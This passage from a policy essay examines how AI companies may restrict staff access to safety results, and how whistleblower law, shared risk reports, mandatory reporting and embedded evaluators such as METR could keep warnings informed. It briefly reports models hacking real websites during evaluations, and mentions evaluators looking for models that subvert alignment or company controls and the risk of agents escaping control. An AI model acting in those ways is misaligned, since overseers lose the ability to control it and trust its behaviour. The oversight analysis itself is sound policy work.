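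Even if none of the accountants who moved abroad would now blow the whistle, their loss would probably offset only part of the rewards' effect on warnings. A 7% cut in the number of informed employees cancels a rise of about 7.5% in each one's chance of warning, and rewards of up to 30% of a large fine probably raised that chance by more.

Berger and Lee found improvement at American companies under the same program, while Lin and colleagues found deterioration at foreign ones. One explanation is that the foreign companies could easily locate their accountants elsewhere. An AI company in San Francisco can't easily move its researchers to a place where California law doesn't apply, but it can hide a test result from them by changing a file permission. That costs far less than hiring staff in another country.

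There is also some evidence that companies tell outsiders less after whistleblower laws pass. *The Negative Externality of Whistleblower Protection Legislation for Investor Welfare* (Fung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared companies in OECD countries (mostly rich economies) that adopted such laws with companies in countries that did not. The United States was not among the adopting countries. After a law passed, companies' share prices became more likely to crash, which can happen when managers hold back bad news until it all comes out at once. A crash could also mean that the law worked and a whistleblower revealed the news, but the study found other signs that less information was reaching investors, including more frequent earnings disappointments. These results concern what companies tell the market, so they don't show whether employees knew less.

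### Whether companies expect to lose

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) links whistleblower involvement to higher fines for companies and longer prison sentences for guilty executives. Whistleblowers may come forward about the worst cases, so they may not have caused the whole difference. Still, executives who expect longer sentences when employees help the government have good reason to withhold information from employees.

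In *Whistleblowing Allegations and Payout Policy*, Amin, Chowdhury and colleagues studied 1,329 whistleblowing incidents at US companies from 2002 to 2023. They found that dividends fell by 19.2% after allegations, and they think companies wanted to keep cash available for lawsuits. But the companies also bought back more of their own shares, and the total they paid to shareholders did not change significantly.

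Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman (2015) found that the stock market reacted positively overall to 21 events in the making of the SEC's whistleblower program. The gains tended to be larger at companies with weak internal whistleblower programs or with managers who were hard to remove. Companies that lobbied on the rules had faced more allegations of retaliation. Other news on the same days could have moved the prices, but the pattern suggests that a warning right can benefit shareholders while threatening the managers who control access to internal information.

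Internal warnings may be useful to companies. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied records from a firm that runs reporting hotlines for other companies. Companies whose employees used these hotlines more tended to face fewer lawsuits and lower government fines later. This comparison can't show that hotline use caused the difference, since a well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

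Employees who sued in the cases Dey and colleagues studied described much worse responses from their companies. They said the companies usually ignored the problem they had raised, tried to cover it up in 10% of cases, and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. These are plaintiffs' accounts, and employees whose companies fixed the problem had little reason to sue.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

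The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, provides unusually direct evidence of how exposure changes what insiders say to one another. Staff recorded meetings of its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, to prepare the minutes. Most members did not know that the Fed kept the full transcripts. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed disclosed that it had them and agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

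In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to classify the topics members discussed before and after the change. They compared newer members with experienced ones because newer members have more of a reputation to build and should react more strongly to being watched.

After 1993, the newer members came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures when discussing the economy, but they also took less part in debate. Hansen, McMahon and Prat measured how much each member's remarks influenced what others talked about later, and concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the loss of open debate.

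A similar change at an AI company could weaken warnings even if the company does not restrict access to information. If employees at a launch meeting expect that someone may repeat their words to the attorney general, they might bring better evidence, but they might also keep half-formed doubts to themselves. A colleague who could have connected such a doubt to a test result would then not hear it.

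The comparison is limited because the Fed published the whole record on a fixed schedule, while a protected disclosure is uncertain, usually confidential and about a particular danger. An AI executive can also respond by inviting fewer people to meetings, which the Fed chairman could not do because the law sets the committee's membership. The transcripts omit anything that members began to say in private instead, and the method would miss caution that affected new and experienced members equally.

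### Where the 40% figure comes from

Supporters of warning rights often say that whistleblowers uncover about 40% of fraud. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives this figure, compared with 16.5% for internal audits, and cites a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal. The numbers match a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which tips uncovered 39.1% of cases and internal audits 16.5%. Amin and colleagues cite 43% from the survey's 2024 edition.

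Investigators in the survey describe the largest case they recently worked on. The survey covers occupational fraud, in which people steal from or deceive the organization they work for. The employer is usually the victim and wants to hear about the fraud, so it has no reason to hide the facts from potential informants. A company that conceals a danger from the public does have a reason to hide them.

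"Tips" also includes reports from customers, suppliers and anonymous callers. Only about half of the tips came from employees, so employee tips account for roughly a fifth of all cases. Many of those employees told a manager or a hotline and didn't need a whistleblower law.

Fraud that companies themselves commit is a better comparison for AI. Dey and colleagues cite a study of 216 such cases between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than any other group, while auditors revealed 10% and the SEC 7%. Like the 40% figure, the 17% is a share of discovered frauds, so it leaves out any that companies kept hidden from their employees and everyone else.

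## Ways to keep warnings informed when secrets are restricted

A company can closely guard its model weights and training methods and still let most of its staff read evaluation results, incident reports and risk assessments. A spy wants the weights and training code because a rival could use them to copy the system. An employee deciding whether to give a warning needs to know that the model failed a test, what the test measured and what managers plan to do about it, but she rarely needs the weights or the code.

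In the access model, separating safety results from secrets roughly triples the chance of a warning. At the invented company where every reader added to the risk of theft, only about 34 of 1,000 employees knew of the danger, and the chance of a warning was 3.3%. If the company could describe the danger in a form useless to a thief, it would tell about 112 people, and the chance would rise to 10.6%. This separation means the company no longer has to hide safety results to prevent espionage, but a company that also fears warnings will keep hiding them unless something else stops it.

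### When the safety result is the secret

Anthropic removes text from the public versions of its risk reports that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The separation fails in the same two cases.

Misuse is the easier problem because a company can share a model's test scores while restricting the transcripts. Suppose a model gives useful help with a pathogen in 14 of 20 trials. Employees can see the danger from the score, but they might learn how to make the pathogen from the transcripts. If the transcripts are restricted, most people who see the score can't check whether the graders scored the trials fairly.

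Commercial secrets are harder to cut out. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Such a speed-up is a safety concern because people may not keep up with what the models can do, but competitors would also like to know how Anthropic achieved it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR added that some of the redactions are difficult to describe without revealing what they hide.

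The technique behind OpenAI's Astra model raises the same difficulty. If a method of building a model makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor, nobody can fully explain the danger without describing the method. A company can still tell its whole staff the conclusion and show the evidence to a smaller group, but the rest of the staff then have to trust that group's judgment.

### Letting staff read risk reports

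Anthropic already shares a good deal internally. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all its models, including those it runs only internally, and the company expects to issue a new one every three to six months. In a separate early 2026 report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic states that its technical employees can read the text it redacted for the public. It said the same about a pilot report in 2025. This practice excludes non-technical staff, and Anthropic could handle future reports differently, because its statements only describe how it handled these particular documents.

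Giving many employees a document that combines facts from different teams counters several effects of compartmentalization. More people are informed, each can see facts from other teams, and an anonymous warning is harder to trace. In the access model, a company that had to inform all 1,000 employees would face a 63% chance of a warning, or 86% after a law doubled each person's willingness to warn. Real employees would differ in how likely they are to understand the document or act on it, so the true gain would be smaller.

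Employees can also notice mistakes in a report about their own work. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February report and found that the company had miscounted a staff survey, treating one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence did not show this. Someone who had filled in the survey might have caught the miscount too.

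Staff who can read both the private and the public version of a report can compare them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) makes this comparison for Anthropic's August report, using what METR disclosed about the private text. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but wrote that it might plausibly have exceeded two. One indicator in the private version implied 1.97. The public wording was defensible, so this difference would be weak grounds for a complaint. But under SB 53 any employee of a covered developer may report a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and an employee who has read only the public version cannot tell whether it contains one.

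The main drawback is leaks, since a document with a thousand readers is likely to reach a journalist eventually. A company could also evade the commitment by keeping bad news out of the report, perhaps by sharing it only in conversation or in a memo to three executives. Zvi Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much the August report revealed, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he made his approval conditional on the company "not silently omitting the worst of it". The August report was also a month old when it appeared.

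A large developer could make its commitment to share the report with staff harder to abandon by writing it into the safety framework that SB 53 requires. Hiding the report from staff would then be a violation that any employee could report, and the company would have to publish a justification for dropping the commitment. A company that expected to want secrecy later would hesitate to write it in for the same reason.

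### Warning someone who can judge the evidence

An employee who can't publish a secret may still be able to show it to an official. A confidential channel lets her include the technical evidence that makes a report convincing, and it exposes less of the company's technology than a newspaper story would. In their guide to AI whistleblowing law, Ganz and Koch recommend such channels and do not ask American legislators to protect public disclosure. They write that international best practice protects public disclosure in cases of grave danger, but that the United States has no precedent for this.

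Ganz and Koch want the receiving agency to have technical AI expertise, or ready access to it, and to accept anonymous reports and respond to them. The EU directive requires an authority to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch argue that without such deadlines, potential whistleblowers tend to assume that nothing will happen. They also want agencies to publish anonymized figures on the reports they receive.

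The EU's AI Office opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025, according to Transformer. Ganz and Koch call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specializing in AI, though both advised on it. Someone with a worrying test result can send it to an office that supervises AI models. In California, the result would go to the attorney general, who the Institute for Law & AI notes has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law.

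A capable authority could also make companies more secretive. If officials understand a report and act on it, the warning does the company more harm, and in the access model doubling that harm halved the chance of a warning. Keeping reports confidential has the opposite effect because it spares the company bad publicity. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Because a company can prevent reports by keeping employees from learning anything to report, a better reporting channel needs to come with wider access to information.

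A dispute in Britain shows the difference between publishing a secret and showing it to an authority. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said that the missing text could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11. His reply meets Anthropic's stated reason fairly well, since competitors learn nothing from a document that stays with the committee. But a committee of politicians is not the expert agency that Ganz and Koch have in mind, and it could ask for the assessment only because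 it knew that an evaluator had written one. It could not have requested a test result that it didn't know about.

AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for employees who aren't sure they have anything to report. They can anonymously ask jointly selected independent experts questions on a secure platform, and are meant to do so without revealing confidential information. For example, an engineer who knows only that a model behaved strangely in one test might ask how developers normally interpret such behaviour and what they would check next.

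This partly makes up for compartmentalization, because the expert can tell her whether the piece she holds would matter. But the expert can't supply the other pieces, so if the danger depends on a release date that another team knows, even a very good answer will be conditional. She also takes a legal risk if she says too much, since SB 53 does not list private experts among the people who may receive a protected disclosure. A company could ban its staff from using the service, but the ban would be hard to enforce against anonymous questions that contain no secrets.

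### Reports that need no whistleblower

If a company must report dangers to the state, the state doesn't have to rely on an employee to come forward. Besides incident reports, SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They matter most for models that the public can't examine.

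The duty has a large gap. SB 53 gives covered employees the right to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk but, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, does not require the company to report one. A company that finds its model can help make a biological weapon may therefore have no incident to report until somebody is hurt, although its next summary should reflect the risk. The office that receives the summaries also lacks clear power to make the company change anything.

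Company reports can still reveal serious failures without a whistleblower. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious item in that month's risk report. But the public didn't learn of the gap until about four months after it closed, and an employee could have reported it while it was open.

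A company can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. Mowshowitz complained that the company had missed them until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, then asked whether there were any others and whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it beforehand. Casar's office released a follow-up letter that lists these among the questions Anthropic had failed to answer fully.

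A stricter duty to disclose could make companies less eager to notice problems. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR acknowledged this danger in a note on what developers should disclose, and proposed letting them share some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. That would lower the commercial cost of a report without removing the incentive to avoid bad news. A rule specifying which tests to run, and how often, would do more to reduce that incentive, but it would be hard to keep up to date while models and testing methods change every few months.

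Mandatory reports would work better if staff could read them. An engineer who ran a failed test usually can't tell whether the company included it in its summary to the state. If she could read the summary, she would see any omission, which could be a violation. She could then report it even though she knew about only one test, much as Tyler Shultz could report Theranos for its handling of one kind of sample.

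### Outsiders with an employee's access

An outside evaluator can read results from teams that don't talk to each other, and has no equity in the company or long friendships there. If an employee gives a warning, the evaluator may be able to confirm it.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it would show that information to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. Six employees of METR, an independent evaluator, received company equipment, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic does not pay METR and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

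Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported. However, Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

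METR's November assessment describes a broader power, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Work on the assessment began on August 12, two months before the announcement, so its terms may have differed from those announced. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that they are missing most of the best evidence, which is much better than not knowing.

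An earlier exercise had gone more smoothly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company escape its control. METR found that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions it marked. The later assessment covered how fast Anthropic's research was moving, a subject much closer to the company's trade secrets.

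OpenAI has delivered less than Sam Altman promised in September, when he offered evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with the research organizations Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls. They will have "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

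NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers thought this fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and hoped that the pilot would lead to more. But he noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. An assessor with a fixed subject can study it in depth, but is less likely than an employee to come across a danger that nobody asked her to look for.

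Deep access also gives spies more people to target. In August METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March somebody stole a key for using public models, and in May attackers probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but regarded both incidents as near-misses. Evaluators may also need the most valuable secrets. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that reproducing a test can require access to a model's weights, though a company can often let evaluators run a model on its own computers without giving them a copy.

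### Evaluators need permission and guides

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal powers to demand records, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. A company that expects bad findings can refuse an evaluation, limit what it covers, or let the agreement lapse. It could also choose an evaluator unlikely to be difficult, a risk critics illustrate with conflicts of interest in the auditing industry.

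*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) offers a partial answer to the problem of friendly evaluators. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own view and tell a thorough investigation from a weak one. Publication also lets rival companies learn from each other's safety work, and it involves people who would suffer from a catastrophe but don't profit from speed. She accepts that redactions limit these benefits. The limit is severe in the November assessment, published six weeks after her essay, where outsiders can read METR's reasoning but can't check much of the evidence behind it.

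Someone other than management could also order the evaluation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, may request an outside review of its risk reports. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thought it should next time, though METR did review one part of that report in the course of its own work. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a law gave evaluators a right of entry, companies couldn't respond to bad findings by ending the arrangement.

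Legal access would not settle the other half of the objection, that evaluators rely on the same insiders as everyone else. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, its non-public evidence came from existing company documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its review of the February 2026 report also used evidence from an earlier review, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions and shown METR five passages redacted from the public version of another report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the autumn assessment involved about fifteen staff interviews over eleven weeks. If a company divides information so finely that no interviewee recognizes a danger, its evaluators may not hear about the danger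 either.

The access model shows how much this matters. At the company with $L=100$, secrecy was pointless when inspectors found the danger 75% of the time, so the company informed all 1,000 employees. Suppose instead that inspectors find it 75% of the time when everyone knows, but only 30% of the time when the company restricts the fact. The company then does best by telling about 169 people. The chance that the authority learns of the danger, from inspectors or employees, is 41%, compared with 91% if the inspectors had needed no help.

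Evaluators who can search documents and logs themselves depend less on people to guide them, so direct access to internal systems is more valuable than more interviews. They still benefit when an employee points out that a particular log looks odd. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, Korbak and colleagues asked for clear written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot do cover discussions with employees.

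Company rules can change, and American law does not seem to protect an employee for what she tells an evaluator. Legislators could protect disclosures to evaluators whom the company has admitted and bound to secrecy. This would add fairly little risk to trade secrets, since the company has already decided to trust these people, but companies might then admit fewer evaluators.

### Contractors and routine warnings

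SB 53's protections mostly leave out contractors and outside evaluators, so a company can keep dangerous facts from protected employees by hiring an outside firm to run its tests. Ganz and Koch would protect both groups, along with board members, former employees and job applicants. Hiring an outside firm would then no longer reduce the number of protected witnesses.

They also want the law to cover *duty speech*, which is what an employee says as part of her job. If a safety tester who writes up alarming results every week is dismissed after one such report, the company may argue that she was only doing her work and never blew the whistle. The best-informed people would then have the weakest protection, because the company pays them to find dangers. Protecting duty speech would burden the company, since nearly every dismissal of a safety researcher would follow some arguably protected report.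 Ganz and Koch would strengthen the protection by presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation.

Both changes let more people warn safely, but neither gives anyone more information. A company can respond by showing contractors less, or by asking testers for raw scores without telling them what the scores are for. The changes are therefore safer when combined with a rule about who may read the results.

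They also recommend protecting anyone whom an employer believes to be a whistleblower or about to become one. SB 53's ban on retaliation appears to protect employees only after they have disclosed something. Under the broader wording, a safety researcher whom managers shut out of a project as a precaution could have a claim before she had learned enough to report. She would still need to prove why they had shut her out.

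### Records of who lost access

Such proof is hard to find because a company doesn't have to record why it left someone off a list. A law could require a large developer to record each time it refuses or withdraws access to safety results, along with the reason, the date and the manager who decided. An investigator could then see whether the company cut access soon after an employee complained, and whether it had treated safety results differently from secrets.

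Suppose the number of people who can read a company's training code falls from 900 to 850 over a year, while the number who can read its evaluation results falls from 400 to 60. A company worried about spies would have done more to protect the code. The figures would give an investigator good reason to ask whether the company feared warnings, though they wouldn't prove it.

The same figures would help an authority tell whether a fall in complaints reflects better conduct or only narrower access. Karl Koch wants companies to publish statistics on the use and results of their internal whistleblowing channels. Readers could interpret a fall from 12 internal warnings one year to three the next much better if they knew whether the number of employees with access had halved.

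When a test report reaches the attorney general, a detailed record of everyone who opened it, or asked to, can be used as a list of suspects. Lawyers for two former Meta employees have alleged that the company keeps such records for its files. A safer design would give managers only the access they need to run the system, keep the individual entries with an independent custodian, and send the authority totals by team and type of document.

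A company could evade the rule by not telling employees that a test took place, because nobody would then ask for the results and be refused. The record would therefore need to list every safety evaluation and how many people could read it. The company could still give "security" as the reason for every decision to restrict access. An investigator would then have to ask the people who made those decisions, but would at least know who they were.
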